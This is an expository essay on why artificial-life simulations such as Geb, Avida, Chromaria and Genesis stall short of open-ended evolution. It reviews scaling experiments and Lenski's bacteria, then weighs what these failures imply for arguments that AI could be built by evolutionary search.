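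Longer genomes explain most of this. A program needs spare instructions that mutation can turn into something useful, but an extra instruction usually slows copying a little. In a large population, selection reliably removes these slightly harmful insertions. In a population of ten, chance often outweighs selection, so the insertions spread and genomes grow. The largest populations also evolved long genomes, but through rare insertions that were immediately useful. Populations of intermediate size were large enough for selection to remove the harmful insertions but too small for many useful ones to arise.

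Of the 100 populations of ten, 47 went extinct after accumulating harmful mutations, and the median of four covers only the survivors. The small populations' advantage also disappeared when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, a bias in the same direction as in many real organisms. Only the largest populations then had a median above zero.

So a larger population does not always evolve more complex organisms, even in the same world with the same rewards. But 10,000 is still a small population, and the results improved again at the top of the range, so they do not show what a population of a billion would do.

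### Geb with more space and larger brains

Geb's evolutionary activity kept rising, but its world had room for only 400 agents, with up to 20 neurons each. Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) tested whether those limits also limited complexity. He varied the length of the world (10, 20, 40 or 80 squares) and the maximum number of neurons per agent (20, 40, 80 or 160). He ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times, with billions of births per run. He measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes it used to grow its network, and took the highest count in the population.

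Complexity levelled off when he raised only one of the two limits, but kept rising when he raised both. This helps to exclude two uninteresting explanations. A larger population has a higher maximum partly because there are more agents to choose from, but if that explained the rise, a longer world alone should have been enough to sustain it. If larger networks had simply collected useless genes, more neurons alone should have been enough.

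The curve he fitted shows how much each increase is worth. If *L* is the length of the world and *m* is the maximum number of neurons, its basic form is

complexity = a + b × log( *Lm* / (*L* + *m*) )

where *a* and *b* are constants. Doubling both *L* and *m* doubles the fraction in the brackets, so it always adds the same amount, *b* × log 2. Taking that amount as one step, the gains over the original settings are:

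| World length | Maximum neurons | Fraction in brackets | Gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 2 |

An infinitely large world with the original brains would be worth no more than doubling both limits once.

Each doubling also adds few genes. Channon's averages all fit on a graph that ends at 18 genes, and his largest setting is three doublings above his smallest, so each doubling can have added at most six genes on average. Doubling the length of the world gives four times as many squares, and each agent can have twice as many neurons, so each doubling takes about eight times as much computing if the agents use the extra neurons. At that rate, 10¹⁵ times as much computing would allow about 17 more doublings, which would add at most about 100 genes.

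This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The data cover only three doublings, and over that range a curve that rose somewhat faster than a logarithm could look much the same. Larger worlds may also need longer runs to reach their full complexity. But Channon drew a similar conclusion. He thought logarithmic growth would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than artificial life has produced so far, but that anything comparable to nature would "almost certainly require a higher order of complexity scaling". How to get such scaling is an open question, and he suggested studying how evolution produces major transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies.

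### Sixty thousand agents

Channon counted genes because it was hard to tell what Geb's agents were doing. In October 2025, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, published *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, which tested how scale affects visible behaviour. They simulated worlds from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the largest of which held more than 60,000 agents.

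Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. They can move, eat, rest, reproduce and, in some versions, attack. There is no fitness function. Each agent has a neural network with a fixed structure, no memory and roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Its offspring inherit a mutated copy of those weights.

One set of worlds had a beach, with water on one side and land on the other. At first, agents that wandered inland could not find their way back, and died of thirst. Their biomass stayed on the land, so the water gradually emptied of it and the population shrank. An agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would have a huge supply of food to itself. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining. They ran each size four times, with and without a built-in compass that told agents which way they were facing:

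| World size | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

With a compass, mining evolved in half of the smallest worlds, so scale made it more reliable but was not necessary. The evidence that mining without a compass requires scale is mixed. It evolved only in the largest world in one set of runs, but in a separate test it also evolved in one of four 256 by 256 worlds that started with 8,192 agents. On an island, where walking straight in either of two directions leads back to water, it evolved without a compass in three of four 512 by 512 worlds.

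To test whether a large world has an advantage only because it contains many small ones, the researchers compared four worlds of 512 by 512 with 16 of 256 by 256 and 64 of 128 by 128, so that each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. With a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. A large world therefore has an advantage over a collection of small ones, partly because its population survives long enough for mining to evolve.

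Size matters more for long sequences of adaptations, in which each must survive until the next builds on it, than for finding a single behaviour once. If each small world has an even chance of evolving mining, the chance that 16 of them all fail is about 1 in 65,000.

### Sight in small and large worlds

Another set of experiments compared agents that could see the squares around them with blind ones, in worlds covered by water. Sighted agents found food more efficiently, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that sight becomes more of an advantage in larger worlds. Their measure of efficiency is the share of the world's biomass that is inside living agents:

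| World size | Average number of sighted agents | Biomass in sighted agents | Biomass in blind agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 37% | 15% |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 37% | 19% |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 38% | 25% |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 41% | 35% |

The gap between sighted and blind agents widened in large worlds, but only because blind agents did worse there. Sighted agents also did slightly worse, and their attacks were no more accurate. By these measures, a population 58 times as large did not evolve better foragers or hunters. Results were more consistent between runs in larger worlds.

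The agents had no memory, so they could not have evolved to learn from experience at any scale. The researchers report mining, foraging by sight and predation. Apart from the long trips inland, Polyworld's few hundred agents were already doing roughly the same things in 1994. However, a wider range of network sizes worked in the larger world, and larger brains seem to need a larger world, as in Geb. In the 256 by 256 world, every population with the smallest networks died out, and so did half of those with the largest. In the 512 by 512 world, both kinds reliably survived and evolved mining.

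### Whether more computing would be enough

Evolution can also stall in large worlds. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) used AI hardware to run Lenia, a cellular automaton in which space, time and cell states are nearly continuous. Patterns in Lenia can move, repair themselves and reproduce. Chan put many of them in one world of 512 by 1,024 cells and let them compete for space, hoping that evolution would continue indefinitely. The patterns were diverse and novel at first, but those that expanded fastest gradually took over, even though Chan had added a rule that killed the inside of any pattern that grew too big. He proposed changing the design of the world, for example by conserving matter and limiting energy.

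The best argument for expecting more from scale comes from neural networks. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* points out that neural networks, like evolutionary computation, were once a versatile but secondary method. That changed in 2012, when researchers used existing techniques and graphics processors to train much larger networks. The paper argues that evolution might also change in kind with vastly more computing, though this is "by no means certain". Evolutionary computation has already used some very large systems, including one of more than a million processors assembled by the company Sentient Technologies. But such projects usually divide the work into parts that hardly interact, which is efficient for engineering but gives none of the benefits of one large ecosystem.

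Researchers have found that the error of a neural network falls predictably as the network and its training data grow. Artificial life has no agreed measure comparable to this error. The nearest thing to a curve like this for artificial life is Channon's, which rises very slowly.

On the other hand, researchers have used very little of the computing power they have. In the largest of the 2025 worlds, 60,000 networks with about 22,500 weights each ran for 1.7 million steps. At two operations per weight, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or a hundred-billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Simulating the world itself took more, but the whole run took no more than about 14 hours on one chip. At the chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, that is at most 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

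The simulations were therefore too small to show that evolution on Earth's scale would stall. The direct tests vary population or area by a factor of a few hundred or a thousand, while the version of Shulman and Bostrom's simulation that needs the least computation is about 10¹⁵ times as large as the biggest training runs. Something new could happen at any scale in between.

But more computing alone would probably not be enough for existing worlds. Once an Avida lineage performs all nine rewarded functions, more processors will not add a reward for a tenth. In Geb, extra space soon stops helping unless brains can grow too, and the 2025 agents could not have remembered anything, however large their world was. Scale made evolution more dependable in the ecological simulations, and it may be necessary for long sequences of adaptations, but so far it has mostly produced what smaller worlds could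 already produce, only more reliably. A big AI company could afford an experiment ten thousand times larger than the 2025 one, which would show whether this changes.

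## Whether the environments or the organisms were too limited

Taylor thinks that artificial worlds stall partly because their designers decide in advance what organisms consist of and what they can do to one another, and evolution soon finds the easy possibilities within those limits. Tierra's programs could not eat one another, for example, and Polyworld's agents had only seven kinds of action. Giving Tierra more memory or Polyworld more agents would not have removed these limits.

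### What the designers fixed

Tierra's parasites could run a neighbour's code, but they could not take instructions from it. The system created the material for each offspring out of nothing, so no organism was food for another. Taylor thinks this removed most of the pressure to evolve weapons and defences. It also ruled out food chains, in which each new species gives others the opportunity to eat it or live on its waste. Echo's agents had to collect resources, but they could never evolve a new way of interacting.

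Sims's creatures were built from a fixed list of sensors and joint forces. Evolution could add more light sensors, but it could not produce a sensor for anything not on the list, such as water pressure. Taylor's solution is to give parts several properties. If a part that evolved as a muscle also happened to respond to light, evolution could later turn it into a simple eye.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, used real hardware to evolve transistor circuits that were supposed to produce a regular wave. Some of the circuits instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had provided a radio receiver, but the metal tracks responded to radio waves anyway. A simulated circuit could have done this only if somebody had programmed its parts to respond to radio waves.

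Another limit is the decoder, the machinery that turns a genotype into a phenotype. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine had one component that read the description, one that copied it and one that controlled the other two. The description covered all three, so a mutation could in principle change how the machine read it. As *Creativity in Evolution* points out, a Tierran genotype covers only the copying and whatever else the program does. The simulated processor reads the genotype, and no mutation can alter the processor.

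A fixed decoder may be less of a problem than the other limits. Almost all life on Earth translates genes into proteins using the same code, which has hardly changed in billions of years, and brains evolved anyway. Evolution changed development instead, the process in which genes switch one another on and off as a body grows. A simulation could therefore keep its lowest-level decoder fixed, as long as organisms could evolve new ways of developing.

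Finally, the surroundings in most of these worlds do nothing on their own. Tierra's memory, for example, changes only when an instruction acts on it. Gravity, drag and light affect every object all the time in a world with simulated physics, so organisms have many more ways to influence one another. Taylor considers Sims's contests over a cube among the most impressive results in virtual evolution because the creatures could interact through any collision their bodies allowed.

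Removing restrictions can also stop evolution. In Core Wars, programs can overwrite one another freely, and they don't survive long enough to evolve much. Ray prevented this by protecting each organism's memory, but that also prevented many kinds of interaction. Of the systems Taylor reviewed, only von Neumann's and Barricelli's had organisms that existed entirely within the physics of their world, with no hidden processor or protected memory, and both kinds were easily damaged. In a freer world, organisms would need to maintain and repair themselves, and Taylor calls combining this with his other requirements a major challenge. His diagnosis is plausible, but he reached it by comparing designs, not by removing one restriction from a world and showing that evolution went further.

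### Five requirements for open-ended evolution

A year later, Taylor, in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reduced the problem to five requirements:

| Requirement | A case that falls short |
|---|---|
| Organisms survive robustly enough to reproduce | Von Neumann's machines, which a disturbance from a neighbour could wreck |
| The medium allows practically unlimited kinds of organism and interaction | Avida, where organisms evolve new calculations but not new senses |
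| Organisms can have offspring more complex than themselves | Neural networks with a fixed structure, as in the 60,000-agent worlds of 2025 |
| Mutations often lead to other organisms that can survive | The Tierra run that stuck at 30 instructions although a 22-instruction program existed |
| Something keeps driving evolution onwards | The six-bit strings scored by their number of 1s, which stop at 111111 |

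Offspring can become more complex in two ways. A parent may copy a description that mutation has extended, as in von Neumann's design, or several organisms may combine, as Barricelli proposed. Taylor notes that artificial life has explored combination much less, despite its importance in biology.

He claims that the five requirements are sufficient as well as necessary. This is hard to test because he gives no threshold for a "practically unlimited" medium or a strong enough drive. If a world seemed to meet all five requirements but stalled, a defender of the list could always reply that its medium was too poor.

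At the York workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, Nathaniel Virgo questioned whether open-ended evolution needs a changing environment. He suggested that it might depend on the fitness landscape, which is how success varies across possible genotypes. If the landscape had many dimensions and many different kinds of solution, and small steps led towards fitter and more complex ones, coevolution might be unnecessary. He tentatively concluded that open-ended evolution in computers might just need larger search spaces, less trivial fitness functions, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time.

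### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made a similar list, but also built a world for testing it. They proposed four conditions:

1. Organisms must meet a minimal criterion, some task that is not trivial, before they can reproduce. On Earth, the task is to survive and build a copy of oneself.
2. New organisms must create new ways to meet the criterion.
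3. Organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Organisms must have room to become larger and more complex without limit.

The creatures in Chromaria are coloured shapes that crawl over a flat surface looking for somewhere to plant themselves. Each has 100 colour sensors, a compass and a neural network, and gets one attempt at planting. If its colours are similar enough to those on the ground, it succeeds and can reproduce. Its body stays there as part of the ground for later creatures. At the start, the ground is white with a coloured border. The creatures don't compete with each other, since every one that plants itself successfully eventually has offspring.

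Soros and Stanley tested the second condition by making planted bodies invisible to other creatures, so those creatures could match only the original ground and border. They ran ten worlds with this change and ten without it, each for 50,000 reproductions. Creatures with new colours spread into new areas in every normal world but in none of the altered ones. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal worlds, by a factor of about 2.5 with one border and 3.4 with another.

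Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, then varied how closely the colours had to match. The program sorts the pixels of the body and of the ground into eight colours and calculates

d = Σ |bᵢ − gᵢ|

where *bᵢ* and *gᵢ* are the shares of colour *i* in the body and on the ground. It treats *d* as a score out of 8, so a 95% match requires *d* to be below 0.4, an 87.5% match requires it to be below 1, and a 75% match below 2. For example, a creature that is half magenta and half blue would get these results:

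| Ground | d | Strict (95%) | Moderate (87.5%) | Forgiving (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% magenta, 40% blue | 0.2 | plants | plants | plants |
| 50% magenta, 20% blue, 30% white | 0.6 | fails | plants | plants |
| 10% magenta, 90% white | 1.8 | fails | fails | plants |
| All white | 2.0 | fails | fails | fails |

The shares on each side add up to 1, so *d* cannot exceed 2. The forgiving criterion therefore lets a creature plant on any ground that has even a little of one of its colours.

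Soros and colleagues ran 50 worlds for up to 350,000 reproductions each. In ten of them, every creature reproduced whatever it did. They divided the possible colours into 216 categories, and regularly checked which ones the breeding population filled and how many separate clusters these formed:

| Criterion | Worlds | Average number of colour clusters | Categories filled during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
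| Strict | 10 | 1.34 | 51 |
| Moderate | 20 | 2.24 | 178.5 |
| Forgiving | 10 | 8.59 | 216 |
| None | 10 | 12.16 | 216 |

Under the strict criterion, the worlds hardly changed. With no criterion, colours varied the most, but the creatures gradually lost the ability to plant and many just crashed into walls. Only planting changes the landscape, so these worlds eventually stopped changing. In worlds with any criterion, the planting success rate roughly doubled.

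The experiment mainly supports a weak form of the first condition. Removing the criterion ended all selection for planting, and mutation tends to destroy any ability that selection doesn't maintain. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour even though it barely tested colour, so the creatures seem to have needed some task, but not a demanding one.

Dolson and colleagues report that Soros later tested the first three conditions and found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all of them to keep changing and producing novelty. This does not show that every world needs them. The test did not cover the fourth condition, which Chromaria only partly meets because a creature's genotype can grow indefinitely, but the neural network it describes has at most 30,448 connections.

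Chromaria's creatures did not become steadily cleverer either. Under the moderate criterion, the landscape grew so complicated that colours became hard to use as signals. Some creatures ignored them and moved in a smooth arc until they faced a particular direction, then planted themselves. Soros and Stanley had argued that endless novelty must eventually bring greater complexity, because the possibilities at any given level of complexity run out. But there may be so many that exhausting them would take longer than anyone could run the program.

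### Measuring one obstacle at a time

*What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, by Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria, proposed measuring the obstacles to continued innovation, because researchers had struggled to measure progress towards open-endedness as a whole. The idea developed into their MODES toolbox, which arranges the signs of open-endedness so that later ones depend on earlier ones. A population must change to produce novelty, and it needs novelty for its complexity and diversity to keep growing. Major transitions, in which several organisms become one, build on complexity and diversity.

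This order can help researchers locate a problem. If a population has stopped changing, a larger genome may not help until new variants have a selective advantage. If the population keeps producing new forms that are no more complex, the genome or the number of neurons may be limiting it. Researchers can then change one factor and see which measures change.

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, tried this with a platform called Genesis. In it, 512 agents live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells where two chemicals react and spread. At each step an agent can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. The system rejects any offspring whose genome costs too much energy to maintain. The main part of the cost is

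0.005 × length^1.5

so a genome of 100 units costs 5 and one of 400 units costs 40. The system adjusts its limits to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable, and brings back old genotypes when novelty falls too low.

Sharma calls this evolution without fitness, but that is debatable. Her companion paper, *Genesis* (2026), says the system selects survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions. This is close to a fitness function with three scores instead of one.

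In the first experiment, 7 of 12 populations kept evolving after Sharma removed the original score for acquiring energy. She measured the complexity of behaviour by how well a computer could compress a record of it, since repetitive behaviour compresses well. In all seven populations, this measure levelled off between 140 and 155.

The second experiment tested whether organisms could raise this limit by altering their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. In ten runs, agents could leave a long-lasting chemical around them. In ten others, they used the same energy but the chemical never appeared. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, and the patterns of agents' actions were equally complex in both.

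The comparison with a sham version is a good design because it separates the effect of the chemical from the effect of making it. But the secreted chemical is not on the paper's list of what agents can sense, which includes only the two background chemicals and their own energy. If agents could not detect the secreted chemical, it is unsurprising that they did not evolve to respond to it. The experiment would then be an example of Taylor's point about fixed sensors, and would not show that altering the environment is useless to organisms that can detect the change.

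Sharma then replaced the direct list of genes with an indirect encoding, a small network that calculates the weights of the agent's controller. She also used NEAT's method of dividing the population into species to protect new structures. In four runs of 5,000 generations, genomes became more complex and the number of species rose, compared with a sham version.

She changed the encoding and the protection together, so we can't tell from the results which was responsible. The results also concern the genome and the number of species, whereas the limit was in behaviour. According to the companion paper, no Genesis experiment has yet met Sharma's criterion for open-ended growth, a continuing rise in the complexity of behaviour.

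A later version evolved the environments too. In one run, the agents' networks grew from about 52 neurons to 467 in 5,000 generations. When Sharma repeated the run with a limit of 52 neurons, evolution stagnated by generation 1,200, with 3 species instead of 12. As in Geb, brain size seems to have limited evolution.

But the larger networks did not do anything very elaborate. Their actions had an entropy of 0.301, about the same as an agent that does one thing 91% of the time and another 9%. They also performed just as well after Sharma removed 80% of their connections, though their performance collapsed at 90%. She takes the sudden collapse as a sign that the work was spread across the whole network, but it could also mean that most of the connections were redundant. These results come from a single author and, for the largest networks, a single starting condition, so they need to be replicated.

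### Eyes, and worlds built for a purpose

In *What if Eye...?*, published in Science Advances, Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues changed the task instead of the organism. They evolved simulated agents whose genes controlled the position and optics of their eyes and the size of their neural networks. Each agent learned to use its eyes during its lifetime.

Agents that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, rather like an insect's compound eye, while those that had to tell objects apart evolved sharper eyes, more like a camera. Lenses also evolved when the genes allowed them. Without a lens, a wide opening lets in plenty of light but blurs the image, and a narrow one makes it sharp but dim. A lens can make the image both bright and sharp.

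The worlds were much simpler than any natural habitat, so evolution does not need a rich environment to produce a well-suited organ. But the researchers chose the tasks and supplied light-sensitive parts and adjustable optics, so evolution did not have to invent sight. It found a good eye for each task among those their encoding could describe.

Shulman and Bostrom similarly answered the worry that simulated environments are too poor by arguing that a world designed for evolving intelligence might work better than a copy of nature. Taylor partly agrees. He thinks that if the goal is human-like intelligence, it may make sense to give up some evolutionary freedom and start with a more complex ancestor that can already learn and communicate.

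Avida's rewards for simpler logic functions support this for cases where researchers know the intermediate steps. But people are not very good at guessing those steps, as POET and the polynomial experiments by Cicala and colleagues showed.

How well a purpose-built world works therefore depends on how well its designer knows the steps toward the goal, and nobody knows the steps to general intelligence. Soros and Stanley argue similarly that no person could think up a series of tasks rich enough to keep open-ended evolution going without limit. A designer could instead build a world that generates its own tasks, as POET does, but would then have to ensure that some of those tasks reward thinking.

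### Bacteria in a dull environment

Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* separates the limits of the organisms from those of the environment. Bacteria have almost everything that Taylor found missing from software. They build themselves from matter they must collect, their genes encode their own decoding machinery, and every part has countless physical properties. But their surroundings in the experiment are about as monotonous as Tierra's. Since 1988, 12 populations have lived in flasks of warm sugar solution, and every day a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The populations have passed 80,000 generations.

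Their fitness is still rising. Lenski's group measures it by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor, and after 50,000 generations they grew about 70% faster. As Dolson and colleagues note, the results fit a power law, which has no upper limit. Its form is

fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

where *t* is the number of generations and *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose *a* is 0.1. Once *t* is large, making the experiment ten times longer multiplies fitness by only about 1.26, and the next tenfold increase does the same again. The improvement never stops, but it becomes extremely slow.

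The bacteria also created some ecology of their own. In several populations, different types have coexisted because each does better when it is rare. In one well-studied case, the types feed on different substances, including one another's waste. But all 12 populations soon lost the ability to digest ribose, a sugar that was not in the flasks. Organisms in Network Tierra similarly lost their useless sensory genes.

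The most striking new ability appeared in only one population, which began to grow on the citrate in its solution after about 31,500 generations. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate as food when oxygen is present, because its gene for bringing citrate into the cell is inactive in oxygen. In this population, a duplication had placed a copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that switched the copy on.

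The ability to grow on citrate depended on earlier mutations. When Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages, the ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. But how rarely it evolves depends heavily on the conditions. In 2016, a group at the University of Idaho selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained dozens of mutants with the ability, some within weeks.

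Adaptation in the experiment has continued for decades in nearly constant conditions, which supports Virgo's view over the claim that evolution needs environmental change imposed from outside. The experiment also suggests that the simplicity of Tierra's world does not fully explain why its programs stopped improving. A bacterium with more than 4,000 genes has many more ways to improve than a program with 80 instructions.

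However, growing faster does not make a bacterium more intelligent, and a bacterium in a flask of sugar has little use for a nervous system. The experiment is also very short compared with evolution in nature, so the bacteria's limited progress by generation 80,000 does not show that animals could not evolve. Most artificial life runs have been shorter still or have used far simpler organisms.

### A missing principle

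In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, *The Relationship Between Matter and Life*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four possible reasons why artificial life and robots were so much less impressive than living things. The models might have a few settings wrong, be too simple, or lack computing power. The fourth, more radical possibility was that they were missing something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

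Brooks illustrated the last possibility by imagining someone who simulates falling objects without knowing about mass. The objects would seem to fall correctly, but something would look wrong when they collided, and more computing power would not help. Without invoking a mysterious life force, he suggested that biologists and computer scientists might lack a concept or a kind of mathematics that would make sense of what they already see.

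*Open-endedness*, an essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros published by O'Reilly, also suggests that puzzles like the early stalling of evolutionary algorithms often lead to major discoveries.

Brooks's suggestion is hard to test because it does not specify what is missing. If it is right, ordinary changes to a world's design should keep failing, but so far several have helped a little. Letting creatures become part of one another's environment kept Chromaria changing, and a better description of landscapes kept POET producing new courses for longer. These improvements are small compared with what evolution has done on Earth, but they suggest that researchers have not run out of ordinary explanations.

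In 2018, Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil proved that a system with strong open-ended evolution, as they define it, must be undecidable. This means that no single procedure can correctly determine, in every case, which of the system's future states will be well adapted. If one could, the system's complexity could not keep growing steadily.

The reason has to do with how little information it takes to describe a computer run. A simulation with fixed rules and a fixed starting state, including the seed for its random numbers, always produces the same history. Anyone can therefore specify its state at step *t* with the rules, the starting state and the number *t*, so

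information in the state ≤ information in the rules and start + log₂ t + a small constant

Even after 10¹⁸ steps, specifying the step number *t* adds only about 60 bits to a state's description. A procedure that identified the adapted states would make them just as easy to describe, which limits how steadily their complexity can grow.

The proof assumes that the system follows computable rules, and it uses measures of complexity that give random strings a low score. It also concerns growth that continues forever. Tierra's 60,000 instructions of memory can be in only finitely many states, so no version of Tierra on a real computer could sustain such growth. Undecidability is necessary for it but not sufficient, since many undecidable systems never evolve anything. The theorem therefore does not explain why Tierra stalled within a few billion steps, or rule out a finite simulation evolving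 something as complex as an animal before reaching its limit.

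## What the record is evidence for

Several explanations for the plateaus in artificial evolution, such as small populations, fixed senses and short lists of rewards, do not require intelligence to be hard to evolve. The failures may still be evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on the claim in question. Shulman and Bostrom set out the main candidate claims in their paper on evolution and AI.

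### Two arguments from evolution to AI

Both arguments start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, and infer that this was "non-hard" for evolution. "Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life also develop intelligence. In the alternative, called Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops intelligence, by extraordinary luck.

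According to the argument from problem difficulty, if blind evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers should not find it extremely difficult either, whatever method they use. According to the more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers will soon have enough computing power to match evolution's search, and can then produce intelligence by running their own.

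| Premise | Used in | Can simulated evolution test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence | both | No, because it concerns Earth's history |
| This was non-hard for evolution | both | Yes, in principle |
| If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | problem difficulty | Hardly, because engineers have other methods |
| If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long | problem difficulty | No |
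| Engineers will soon have enough computing power to match evolution's search | evolutionary algorithms | Partly, by showing how much of the search they can leave out |

Shulman and Bostrom warn that inferring that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it requires some optimism about engineers, which has to come from other evidence. Too much optimism would make the argument pointless, because sufficiently clever engineers could build an intelligence even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck to produce one.

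An early reader found it odd that a paper about evolving intelligence did not mention how well existing genetic algorithms had done. The complaint seems fair, since Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, had reviewed why these algorithms had ended up with only a modest role as design tools. Yampolskiy, in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, later observed that nobody evolves nontrivial software from scratch without human help, and attributed this to the problem's computational complexity. But if the obstacle is the amount of computation, evolving intelligence could require a great deal of it without depending on luck.

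### Three hypotheses

It therefore helps to split the non-hard case in two, which gives three hypotheses about evolving intelligence:

- **Cheap:** it is non-hard, and runs like the ones researchers have already done would probably have succeeded.
- **Costly:** it is non-hard, but needs far more computing, or a far richer world, than anyone has used.
- **Hard:** it takes extraordinary luck, even on a whole planet.

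Bayes's rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after a failure. It multiplies the hypothesis's earlier probability, called the prior, by the chance of the failure if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With invented priors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the calculation looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the observed failure | Product | Probability afterwards |
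|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Costly | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.499 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.499 |

The failures almost eliminate the hypothesis that intelligence is non-hard and takes little compute to evolve. The other two hypotheses, that it is non-hard but takes a lot of compute and that it is hard, remain equally probable because failure was certain under both. The probability that intelligence is non-hard therefore falls only from 0.6 to 0.501, which modestly weakens the premise that the two arguments share. The record weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms more, because anyone who hoped for quick results from modest computers was relying on the low-compute hypothesis.

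Even that depends on assuming only a 0.01 chance of failure if intelligence is easy to evolve. This figure is too low, because most projects did not aim to evolve intelligence, and many used worlds where it would have been useless. If the chance of failure was 0.5, the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve still has a probability of 0.11.

### How many separate trials

A figure near 0.01 would make sense if there had been 20 independent projects, each with a one in five chance of success under the cheap hypothesis. The chance that all 20 failed would be 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. But projects are not independent if they have the same flaw. Let *s* be the chance that they all share a flaw that makes success impossible. Then

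chance that all 20 fail = s + (1 − s) × 0.8²⁰

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all 20 fail, if intelligence is cheap | Probability of cheap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

With a 0.9 chance of a shared flaw, 20 failures hardly change the prior of 0.2, and 200 failures would do no better.

A shared flaw is quite likely, because the systems borrowed from one another. Ray took ideas from Core Wars for Tierra, Avida's creators took ideas from Tierra, and the designers of several later systems used NEAT. *Creativity in Evolution* reports that the theory behind Tierra and similar worlds usually left out some issues that matter for creative evolution, including how to design the environment and the interactions between organisms.

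Sims's swimmers, Geb's networks and Avida's programs have less in common, so they are closer to separate trials. But they were all tiny compared with natural evolution, and that shared limitation matters most to the hypothesis that general intelligence requires evolution on a much larger scale. Repeated runs of the same world add even less evidence. None of the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for the hardest logic function evolved it, but they all lacked rewards for simpler functions, so together they amount to roughly one trial.

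### Telling costly from hard

A larger run that failed would slightly favour the hard hypothesis over the costly one. Suppose that, if intelligence is non-hard, the computing it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the roughly 22 orders of magnitude between the largest ecological run of 2025 and the least demanding simulation of all Earth's nervous systems. A run 10,000 times as large as the 2025 one would cover four of these, so it would have an 18 in 22 chance of failing under the costly hypothesis and would almost certainly fail under the hard one. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, a failure would change their probabilities to about 0.45 for the costly hypothesis and 0.55 for the hard one.

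That is a small change for such a big experiment, and it assumes that the larger world had no built-in ceiling, such as a fixed list of rewards. A success would change much more, because it would nearly rule out the hard hypothesis.

Researchers can also learn from how complexity grows with scale, long before anything intelligent appears. Larger runs should usually get further if the path to intelligence is smooth, while runs of very different sizes should stop at the same place if it has a gap. Channon found that complexity in Geb kept rising as he enlarged both the world and the brains, which fits a smooth path slightly better. But he counted genes rather than abilities, and the result may reflect only Geb's design. It would be much better evidence of a gap if several differently built worlds all stopped at the same ability, however large they became.

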